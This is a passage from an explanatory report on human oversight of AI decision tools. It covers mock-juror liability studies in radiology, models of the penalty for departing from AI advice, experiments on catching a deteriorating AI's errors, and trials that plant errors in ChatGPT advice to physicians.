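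At the bank, consultants entered a customer's details and the software approved or refused the loan. For each refusal it also produced a page of reasons, which consultants often found hard to believe. They worried about seeming unnecessary to customers, so they hid the page and gave reasons of their own. Mayer and colleagues call this masking. One consultant said it was convenient to blame inflation or a new income threshold, because the customer had no way of knowing. Another insisted that a puzzled customer must have a bad credit record, although the customer knew of no outstanding debts.

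When consultants mask a decision, they use their professional knowledge to make it sound reasonable, even if they doubt it. This can harm customers, who can't correct a mistake in the bank's data without knowing the real reason they were refused. Most customers applied only once or a few times over several years, and some tried another bank, so consultants seldom found out when an explanation hadn't convinced a customer.

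The seed sorters also began by masking. Their machines separated good seeds from bad immediately and irreversibly, and the sorters told managers that rejected seeds were the wrong colour or size without knowing whether that was why. But they dealt with the same managers all the time, and the managers wanted more detail to decide which country should get each batch. The sorters studied the machines' images and learned to connect certain patterns with problems such as late growth. They later ran small research projects comparing the images with results in the field.

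Mayer and colleagues call this enhancing. It let the sorters influence a later decision, about where to send the seed, though it didn't give them back the sorting decision. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had regained some power to change the outcome. Buyers also told them whether the seed was good, and one sorter admitted that this sometimes proved the software right. Urbanside's radiologists rarely got such clear feedback.

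The recruiters had less authority to lose, since managers had long doubted their choice of candidates. They welcomed the software's personality scores as objective evidence and displayed them prominently. When managers complained that the scores meant little without a point of comparison, recruiters spent four months redesigning the reports with developers. The recruiters wrote the score descriptions and chose which groups of employees to compare candidates with.

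The new reports contained a good deal of the recruiters' judgment but presented it as the software's output. Managers relied more on these reports, and one manager who doubted a candidate's motivation cited her high score as a reason to hire her. Presenting the reports as neutral gave managers less reason to ask who had chosen the comparison groups, or why. The recruiters took this greater use as a sign of success, but Mayer and colleagues did not measure whether the people hired did well in the job.

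## Mock jurors and the blame for disagreeing with an AI

Urbanside's radiologists could reject a tool's result without asking permission. But if a radiologist dismisses a correct warning, the patient may sue, and a jury may learn that the tool found what she missed. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this makes jurors blame her more, but that they blame her less if she studied the scan before seeing the tool's result.

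### One reading or two

In March 2026 the psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Health* in which 282 adults judged a hypothetical malpractice case online. In the case, as described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), a 50-year-old patient came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Before giving t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can worsen bleeding, the treating physician needed a CT scan to rule out a bleed in the brain. AI software correctly flagged the scan as abnormal. The radiologist knew about the flag but reported no bleed, and the drug then caused irreversible brain damage.

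In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards, and reached the same conclusion both times. The researchers told participants that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use, then asked whether this one had done so. Of the 142 who judged the single reading, 106 (74.6%) said she had not, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who judged the double reading. With samples of this size, the true gap is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

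The patient's injury was the same in both versions, and the radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed both times, so participants were evidently judging how she worked. They may have thought that a radiologist who read the scan only once had brushed off the AI's warning. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports another interpretation, that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, but this seems unlikely because the radiologist overruled it. The experiment changed both the number of readings and whether she formed her own view first, so it can't show which mattered.

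### What the AI's flag adds to the blame

In an earlier experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, the same group presented the brain-bleed case to 652 participants and a missed lung cancer case to 682. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share who sided with the patient in each of five versions.

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
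|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also found nothing, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found the abnormality, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Disagreeing with a correct AI raised the share of mock jurors who sided against the radiologist by 17 percentage points in one case and 14 in the other. When the AI made the same mistake she did, the share fell slightly, but the drops could be due to chance.

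Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think of AI as magic and always right. Telling mock jurors that half of the AI's alarms were false removed the extra blame in the brain-bleed case, which fits his explanation, but it removed less than half of the extra blame in the cancer case.

Other research suggests that following AI advice is fairly safe. *From Assistance to Autonomy* cites experiments in which mock jurors did not judge clinicians more harshly for following AI advice that matched standard care. *Explainability matters* (2025), a legal analysis, concludes that following the AI appears to be the safer way to limit liability. But Bernstein's group didn't test a case in which a radiologist follows a false alarm and causes needless treatment, so its results cover only one of the two types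 of error.

Real juries would also see a biased sample of disagreements. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, which covers 3,902 emergency scans, the algorithms flagged 24 brain bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. In another 209 scans, at least one algorithm or radiologist disagreed with the rest, and there turned out to be no bleed. If all 209 were false alarms by the software that the first radiologist had rejected, the radiologist was right in about nine in ten such disagreements. Patients have no reason to sue over those, so juries hear only about the cases the radiologist got wrong. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors can see an abnormality themselves once someone has pointed it out, and then find it hard to excuse an expert for missing it.

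### Blaming the hospital

Hospitals face a similar reaction. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues asked people how they would respond after hospital care had injured a patient. In the first study, 299 participants, nearly all British, held the hospital most responsible when AI had acted alone, less responsible when a physician had worked with AI, and least responsible when a physician had acted alone.

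The second study, with 602 participants, compared three ways for physicians to work with AI. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes them. In autonomous collaboration, the AI does the main task and the physician has a limited oversight role. In sequential collaboration, the physician reviews or builds on the AI's output. In interactive collaboration, the physician makes her own assessment and incorporates the AI's output into it.

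Only interactive collaboration clearly reduced blame. Its average responsibility rating was 4.87, about half a standard deviation below the rating for AI alone (5.59) and almost the same as for a physician alone (4.82). Sequential collaboration scored 5.38, but chance could explain the difference from AI alone. Participants also said they would be less likely to complain after interactive collaboration, but the drop in their willingness to take legal action was not statistically significant (p = 0.068).

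If real patients react the same way, a hospital gains little goodwill by having a physician check the AI's work afterwards, so it has its own reason to give the physician time for an independent assessment. But these studies measured only reactions to the hospital, so they can't show whether blame moved from the hospital to the physician.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This protects the technology at the person's expense.

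One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, and operators shut off emergency pumps because an indirect gauge misled them into thinking too much water was flowing. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Early headlines blamed human error. Another of Elish's examples is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and raised the possibility of charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors later charged the driver with negligent homicide, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026).

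Elish accepts that the people in her examples made mistakes, but objects that attention stops with them, partly because of how the rules define failure. Regulators certify an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed under these rules.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't see the fault, and investigators had traced it to the software before most of the public heard about it.

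The radiologist who dismissed the correct flag was not in a moral crumple zone, because the software worked and she was free to agree with it. Elish's idea applies better to reviewers who must sign off on automated decisions without the time or power to change them. The idea also concerns public blame, and Elish leaves legal liability aside.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested whom people blame when the law can't hold a machine responsible. They asked 199 Americans to divide the fault in cases such as one where an AI system deleted a company's data. At first, participants could blame the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, or the AI. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again.

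One participant had given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%. In 71 (73%) of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user. Part of this is arithmetic, because the three remaining shares must again total 100%, and even a proportional increase would raise the victim's and the user's. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found such a shift in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). Blame therefore sometimes moves to the victim or the user, but not usually. The users were also giving an AI instructions, not reviewing its advice.

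### When a recommendation becomes the default

Fear of blame can change what a doctor does even if she weighs the evidence perfectly. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, show how with a mathematical model. Software recommends either a safe action, such as treating a patient, or a risky one, such as sending him home. The doctor combines this advice with what she knows and chooses the action with the lower expected loss. She and the software's designer agree on how bad each mistake is, but she also faces a personal penalty if she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. The recommendation therefore gives her information and also becomes a default that she risks a penalty for rejecting.

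Suppose missing a disease does 10 units of harm and treating a healthy patient does 1. If *p* is the probability of disease, the expected harm is 10*p* without treatment and 1 − *p* with it. The doctor should treat when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9.1%.

Now suppose the AI has flagged the patient, and missing a flagged case adds 15 to the doctor's loss. Her expected loss from leaving him untreated is then 25*p*, so she treats when *p* is above 1/26, or 3.8%.

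A doctor who puts the probability at 5% will therefore treat against her own judgment. Out of 100 such patients, five have the disease. Treating all of them means 95 needless treatments, a loss of 95. Treating none means five missed cases, a loss of 50, so the patients are better off without treatment. But if the doctor treated none, she would also expect five penalties of 15, which would raise her own loss to 125, so she treats them all.

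Her 5% already takes the AI's flag into account, so she is not overtrusting the software. In the model, advice can also be worse than none when the penalty is very high and the doctor knows much more than the software, because she will follow weak advice and ignore her own better information.

The penalty of 15 is an assumption, and the juror experiments suggest it may be too high. In the brain-bleed case, the AI's flag raised the share of participants who sided against the radiologist by about 30%, from 56.3% to 72.9%. If the expected personal loss from a missed disease rose by the same proportion, the flag would add 15 only for a doctor who already expected to lose about 50. Such a doctor would treat at very low probabilities of disease even without the AI. Embarrassment or trouble with her employer could add to the legal penalty, but the experiments didn't measure either.

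The model also assumes that the doctor and the designer agree on how bad each mistake is. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that if the doctor and the designer disagree, a penalty for departing from the advice may improve decisions from the designer's point of view.

### Why the penalty is often lopsided

In the example, the doctor is penalized for missing a flagged disease but not for treating a healthy patient against the software's advice. McLaughlin and Spiess think such one-sided penalties are common. An insurer may object to an unnecessary test, but a malpractice suit is unlikely. A judge who jails someone against the software's recommendation rarely faces criticism, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. Similarly, a manager who turns down a good applicant doesn't see how well that person would have worked.

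A lopsided penalty pushes professionals towards caution when the software recommends it, and much of the harm falls on other people. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology experiments, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists' reluctance to disagree with AI causes anxiety and extra tests for patients and raises healthcare costs for everyone.

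McLaughlin and Spiess also give a psychological reason, loss aversion, which is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Suppose the doctor compares each outcome with what would have happened had she followed the advice, and losses feel 2.5 times as large as gains. She then chooses as if she faced a penalty of 15 for missing a flagged disease and 1.5 for treating a healthy patient against advice. The first penalty is ten times the second because a missed disease is ten times as bad as needless treatment.

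Even the smaller penalty raises the doctor's threshold for treatment from 9.1% to 20% when the software advises against treating. At a probability of 15%, she would fail to treat a patient she ought to treat. Loss aversion can therefore distort decisions in both directions, and loss aversion would remain even if the law changed.

### What would lower the penalty

A recorded first reading has the best evidence behind it. In the brain-bleed case, two readings brought blame down to about the level found without AI. If real juries reacted the same way, reading twice would remove most of the extra penalty. But it takes more time, and Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice must weigh that time against the legal protection for itself. Urbanside's breast radiologists had little time to spare. Whether a first reading also makes diagnoses more accurate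 is a separate question, and it is unknown whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality too.

Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong would take no extra reading time, but it requires a reliable estimate of its error rate. It might also backfire with a very accurate tool. Participants were more forgiving when told that half the alarms were false, but might be less forgiving if told that only one in 50 was.

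Recording the reasons for disagreeing with an AI might protect radiologists, but these experiments did not test this. Some hospitals keep AI findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so a patient's lawyer could find the AI's flag years later. A note made at the time would show why the radiologist rejected it.

Writing such notes also counts as a loss in the model. Suppose a written reason halves the doctor's penalty to 7.5. Her threshold rises to 5.4%, so at a probability of 5% she can follow her own judgment again. But she must write the note every time she disagrees, even when she is right. If the loss from writing it exceeds 0.075, less than a tenth of the loss from a needless treatment, she will go back to treating. The override form in Allegheny County had a similar effect on some workers. McLaughlin and Spiess show that when people incur a loss for every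 departure from advice, right or wrong, they may follow advice they know is mistaken.

Sharing liability with the hospital or the software's maker would reduce what doctors stand to lose, but it would also give them less reason to look carefully at a flag before rejecting it. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm from an AI system, and 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

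Some forms of shared liability protect the patient more than the professional. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Under this rule, the victim can collect full compensation from any one of the defendants at fault, even if the others can't pay. But a careless doctor with good insurance could end up paying a bankrupt software company's share as well as her own.

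McLaughlin and Spiess also propose that software return "don't know" in uncertain cases. This avoids creating a default, so the doctor can use her own information without a penalty. They find that software should usually recommend an action less often if people are afraid to depart from its recommendations. But if the doctor would otherwise have seen a full risk score, withholding it deprives her of some useful information.

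### From mock jurors to real cases

Researchers use invented cases because most malpractice claims end in private settlements and the rest take years to reach a verdict. The mock jurors answered alone after reading a short description, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, argue with each other, and may also have to decide whether the mistake caused the injury and how much money to award.

Deliberation could shrink or enlarge the effect of reading the scan twice. If courts drew juries of 12 at random from people like those in the *Nature Health* experiment, about 94% of juries would start with a majority against the radiologist who read the scan once, compared with about 47% for the one who read it twice. The 22-point gap between individual jurors could therefore become a much larger gap between juries, unless the evidence or the discussion changed jurors' minds.

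The results could also matter for cases that never reach a jury, since lawyers settle partly based on what they expect a jury would do. But Bernstein warns that public views of AI are changing quickly.

The penalty a radiologist expects for disagreeing with an AI depends on what she believes a jury would do. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. The mock-juror studies included no practising radiologists, so they can't show how often that fear changes a diagnosis.

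## Physicians reading heart sounds while the AI failed

Jurors seem to blame a radiologist less if she reads a scan before seeing the AI's result, but this doesn't show whether reading first helps her catch the AI's mistakes. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with physicians who classified heart sounds while the AI advising them got steadily worse. Answering first did not help them, although it had helped in an earlier experiment with photographs of food, where the AI's mistakes were much easier to see.

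### Forty recordings in four blocks

The study counts all 48 participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were residents. Each listened to 40 recordings through headphones, replaying them as often as they liked, and marked each one normal or abnormal. Abnormal mostly meant a heart murmur. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had edited its recommendations to be less accurate with each block of ten recordings.

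Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half used cognitive forcing. They listened and answered, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

| Block | AI's accuracy | AI's mistakes | Physicians' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality | Better than the AI, worse than unaided |
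| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities | Better than the AI, worse than unaided |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities | 58%, still worse than unaided |

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight. A person with an AI should either beat the AI alone or at least do no worse than she would unaided. The physicians missed the first standard in block 1, where they would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation. In that block they must have overridden, on average, between 10% and 21% of the AI's correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught its one mistake. They missed the second standard in the other three blocks.

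Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong, and the physicians caught 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Those who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation caught 52%, and those who saw it first caught 65%. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be chance (95% interval about −2 to 27 percentage points). The groups' results did diverge across the four blocks by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.037). The experiment gives good reason to doubt that answering first helped, but much weaker evidence that it did harm.

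The screen displayed a picture of each sound, and in the last block this picture also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that the system had broken. Schlicker and colleagues therefore can't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the bad advice. But the answer-first group's initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout, which suggests that the advice caused most of the loss in accuracy. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, anyone who switched to agree with it gave up a correct answer.

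### Self-doubt instead of suspicion

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline. Answering first made no clear difference to whether participants reported the decline either.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians questioned themselves more than the AI. In the answer-first group, confidence in the first answer fell even though those answers were no less accurate, and it fell sooner than trust in the AI did. This difference in timing is weak evidence, and across both groups, confidence in the final answer dropped from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, while trust in the AI dropped by almost the same amount, from 3.40 to 3.03.

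Still, self-doubt was a reasonable response to what the physicians had heard about the AI. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree only when exactly one of them is right. Only the AI is right in 19.2% of all cases (0.96 × 0.20), and only the physician is right in 3.2% (0.04 × 0.80). The AI is therefore right in 86% of their disagreements, and she should usually defer to it. If its accuracy has dropped to 50%, she is right in 80% of their disagreements and should keep her own answer. She can't tell from a single disagreement which situation she is in.

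The number of disagreements is a better clue to the AI's accuracy. This physician would disagree with the AI about 2.6 times in ten when it was 90% accurate, five times at 50% and eight times at 0%. But frequent disagreement could also mean that she is bad at classifying recordings. Only one in six participants had used digital heart recordings before, and on average they rated their listening skills as middling, so many may have blamed themselves rather than the AI.

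### Experiments on who answers first

The best-known evidence for cognitive forcing comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The researchers showed 199 members of the public photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave the right advice 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

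When the AI was wrong, people identified the right ingredient 27% of the time with the three forcing designs, compared with 8% when the advice appeared immediately. People without AI identified it 49% of the time on the same questions. Forcing therefore restored some of the judgment lost to the AI, but far from all of it. The three designs did not differ detectably, so any interruption may have helped as much.

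With right and wrong advice combined, forcing made almost no difference (57% against 56%). Those figures imply that when the AI was right, people in the forcing designs found the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for the others. Forcing seems to have raised the detection rate partly by making people less willing to take good advice. It also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than those who don't, at least on the full task, which included choosing a good replacement.

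Evidence from physicians is more mixed. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from 12 photographs each. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's first and later reconsidered with it hidden. The researchers called physicians deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. When a language model explained the AI's diagnosis, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher among those who saw the AI's diagnosis first.

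Xu describes this as "particularly strong deference" in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which accompanied the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. That wording is stronger than the statistics support. After adjusting for differences between participants, the gap was 12 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 29, which includes zero. Physicians' final accuracy was about the same whether or not they saw the AI first. The published abstract, listed in Stanford University's *All Publications*, concludes more cautiously that seeing the AI first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

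The measure of deference can also include mistakes that physicians would have made without the AI. Unaided, their first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Someone with that accuracy would get both of two photographs wrong 78% of the time, and could count as deferential if the AI got the same two wrong. Physicians' accuracy barely fell when the AI was wrong, but it was already low. Medical students relied on the AI more when they saw the same photographs, so experience probably gave some protection.

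*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 American physicians. Those who consulted a customised version of GPT-4 first scored 85% overall, and those who answered before consulting it scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. The AI-first group did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so following it was usually a good policy, and the trial provides little evidence about catching its mistakes.

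Physicians in the answer-first group pasted their answers into the software, and the transcripts suggested that the AI's supposedly independent analysis then leaned towards those answers. An organisation that wants two separate opinions has to hide the physician's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the physician.

### When a first answer is worth defending

The AI in the food experiment erred by overlooking an ingredient that was clearly visible in the photograph. A participant who had already picked that ingredient could look again, see it and reject the advice. A physician could not confirm a faint murmur as easily, because checking the AI's answer meant replaying the recording and classifying it again, which was the original task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took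 less effort than solving the problem alone. Giving a first answer before seeing the AI's advice probably also reduces overreliance only under that condition.

A physician's confidence in her first answer also matters, because if she only half believes it, she will easily drop it for one from a system she thinks is 96% accurate. A first opinion was not enough at Urbanside either. Only the chest radiologists there, who had other images to check, regularly went on to question the tool.

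Cognitive forcing can do less on a difficult task, even for a confident person. If she can name only one skin disease in nine from a photograph, most of the first answers she defends will be wrong. From block 2 onwards in the heart-sound experiment, however, physicians' first answers were more accurate than their final ones, so the first answers were worth defending.

These differences suggest that answering first helps most when professionals are fairly accurate alone, know it, and can point to something that settles a disagreement. This explanation fits the experiments but is untested, because none of them varied the three conditions separately. The experiments also differed in who took part and how many answers were possible. *AI Watchdog* cites another failure, in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on 373 people's decisions about psychiatric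 patients' risk of violence. This result would fit the explanation if the participants had little to check the advice against, but it could equally reflect motivation, because forcing failed particularly among those who like mental effort least.

### Physicians who saw their patients recover

The heart-sound procedure included no feedback on whether an answer was right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) describes two online experiments in which 223 physicians learned what happened to their patients, which one might expect to help them recognize a bad tool.

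Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was useless because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and did nothing for either group in the second.

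| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| True effectiveness, out of 100 | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Physicians' rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
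| Physicians' rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the average physician treated about ten fewer of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients than of the 30 others. Treatment would have cured about five more of those ten.

To discover that the classification was wrong, a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients in each group. But when she followed it in the first experiment, she left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients did without the drug. Her choices also made the classification look right. Because she gave an effective drug to more of the "high sensitivity" patients, about 65% of them recovered, compared with 48% of the others. Allegheny's closed reports and the bail courts' jailed defendants posed a similar problem.

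That can't explain the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered whether or not they got the drug. Among "low sensitivity" patients, a physician would typically have seen about eight of 11 recover with the drug and 13 of 19 without it. Physicians still rated the drug's effectiveness for these patients at 47 out of 100. Vinas and colleagues attribute this to an illusion of causality, in which people credit a treatment because many patients recover after it, even though patients are just as likely to recover without it.

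Following the AI may have been sensible at first. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and could reasonably have assumed that someone had validated the classification. Vinas and colleagues accept this, but argue that the final ratings should still have reflected the recoveries. This is persuasive for the second experiment, in which the physicians had plenty of untreated patients for comparison.

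It is less clear that AI was the cause. The study had no comparison group in which a colleague had classified the patients, and physicians' attitudes to AI made no detectable difference. An earlier study by the same researchers found the same pattern among internet users, although it did not present the classification as coming from an AI. Physicians may find it hard to unlearn a label, whatever its source.

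### Testing reviewers with planted errors

In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound study, Neely (2026) proposes that organisations plant known errors in reviewers' work and measure how many the reviewers catch. Neely also proposes that organisations set thresholds at which "the machine must defer".

In practice, the organisation would choose past cases whose correct answers it has since confirmed. It would give each one a wrong recommendation of a kind the tool really makes, then mix these cases into ordinary work. Staff should know that such tests happen but not which cases are tests. Someone must also intercept each test decision before it affects a real person.

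Suppose the reviewers override 45 of 60 planted errors. Their detection rate in the test is 75%, but another 60 errors might have given a different result. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number planted and *z* is 1.96, the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 45 caught out of 60, the range is about 63% to 84%. If the organisation requires a detection rate of at least 70%, this result doesn't show that its reviewers meet the standard. The range would be 53% to 89% for 15 out of 20, and 69% to 80% for 180 out of 240.

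The formula treats the 60 results as independent, so it understates the uncertainty if two careless reviewers account for most of the misses. The test also cannot rank individuals, because each of the ten reviewers would get only six planted errors. Someone whose true detection rate is 75% would catch all six 18% of the time and three or fewer 17% of the time.

The test also needs correct recommendations with confirmed answers, because a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. Suppose the reviewers wrongly override 12 of 120 correct recommendations, or 10%. If the tool gives yes-or-no advice and is wrong in 5% of real cases, then out of 1,000 cases the reviewers would miss about 13 of its 50 errors and add 95 of their own, raising the total from 50 to about 108. If the tool is wrong in 20% of cases, they would cut the total from 200 to about 130. With the same test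 results, review can therefore help or do harm, depending on how often the tool is wrong in real cases.

### What planted errors miss

An organisation can't learn from planted errors how often the tool is wrong in real work, because it decides how many to plant. To find out, it needs to check a random sample of ordinary cases, including those where the reviewer and the tool agreed. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal for experts to audit medical AI in this way after it reaches the market, as part of a plan to depend less on busy clinicians.

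An organisation can plant only errors it already knows how to recognise, and these are probably easier to catch than the tool's real mistakes. A hospital's staff could catch 75% of glaring errors and still miss most faint murmurs.

Reviewers may also behave differently during a test. If planted errors make mistakes more common than usual, people may start to expect them and look harder. Neely doubts that someone approving an AI's output 50 times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment.

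A reviewer risks nothing by rejecting a planted error, but rejecting a real recommendation may hurt her performance figures or annoy her manager. NaviHealth's coordinators would have passed such a test in the antibiotics cases, but physicians overruled them. So an organisation also has to track real overrides to see how many are upheld and what happens to the people who make them.

Finally, a test of separate errors won't show whether anyone would notice a gradual decline like the one in the heart-sound experiment. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to notice it than a physician with patients waiting, because they can track results across many cases. Recording physicians' first answers would help. If physicians are right 80% of the time and the AI's accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, they will disagree with it in 44% of cases instead of 26%. One physician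 could easily overlook that change in ten cases, but it would be clear in 1,000. Checking a random sample of the disagreements would then show whether the AI or the physicians had got worse.

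## Physicians and others given wrong advice by a language model

Two randomised trials in Pakistan tested physicians by planting errors in advice from ChatGPT, much as Neely proposes that organisations test their reviewers. ChatGPT writes out its diagnosis and reasoning in fluent prose, whereas the heart-sound software only called a recording normal or abnormal. All the physicians had taken a course on using language models and judging their answers, but wrong advice still lowered their scores in the first trial. In the second, a warning displayed beside the advice raised scores.

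### Trained physicians and planted errors

Qazi and colleagues, led from the Lahore University of Management Sciences, ran the first trial between June and August 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. For each patient, they could use ordinary medical references and choose whether to open a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o.

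Half the physicians received the six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into three of them. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the errors as subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group had written them. They gave points for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. A participating physician's first-choice diagnosis earned 18, 9 or 0 points, according to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

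| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with altered advice diagnosed the other three correctly about 62% of the time, compared with about 90% for physicians with sound advice.

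The physicians were free to choose whether to consult the model, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group did. If the errors affected only those physicians, their accuracy on the altered cases fell by roughly 40 percentage points. Consulting the model was still reasonable, because in an earlier trial by the same team, described by LUMS, physicians using GPT-4o averaged 71%, compared with 43% for those using conventional resources. Physicians who have found a tool that useful will probably use it even if their employer doesn't require it.

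The result suggests that training alone may not solve the problem, but it doesn't show that the training was useless, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. A trial that assigned the course at random would show how much it helps, provided it also measured whether trained physicians reject more good advice.

### Wrong advice from an AI or from anyone

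In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that it shows the effect of wrong information in general. A plausible but mistaken diagnosis may mislead a physician, whoever wrote it. Both groups in the trial received advice from ChatGPT, and only its accuracy differed, so the trial can't show whether the physicians gave the advice extra weight because it came from a machine.

To settle this, researchers would need a control group that received the same altered text but believed a human colleague had written it. They would also need a group that received the sound text under the colleague's name, in case physicians rely more on one source whether it is right or wrong. If the errors lowered scores more under ChatGPT's name, the extra drop would be due to automation. If they lowered scores equally under both names, warning physicians about AI in particular would miss much of the problem,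 and physicians would need to check any second opinion against the patient's details. The trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues varied the label and found that only the AI label had a significant effect, but its players were not physicians diagnosing patients.

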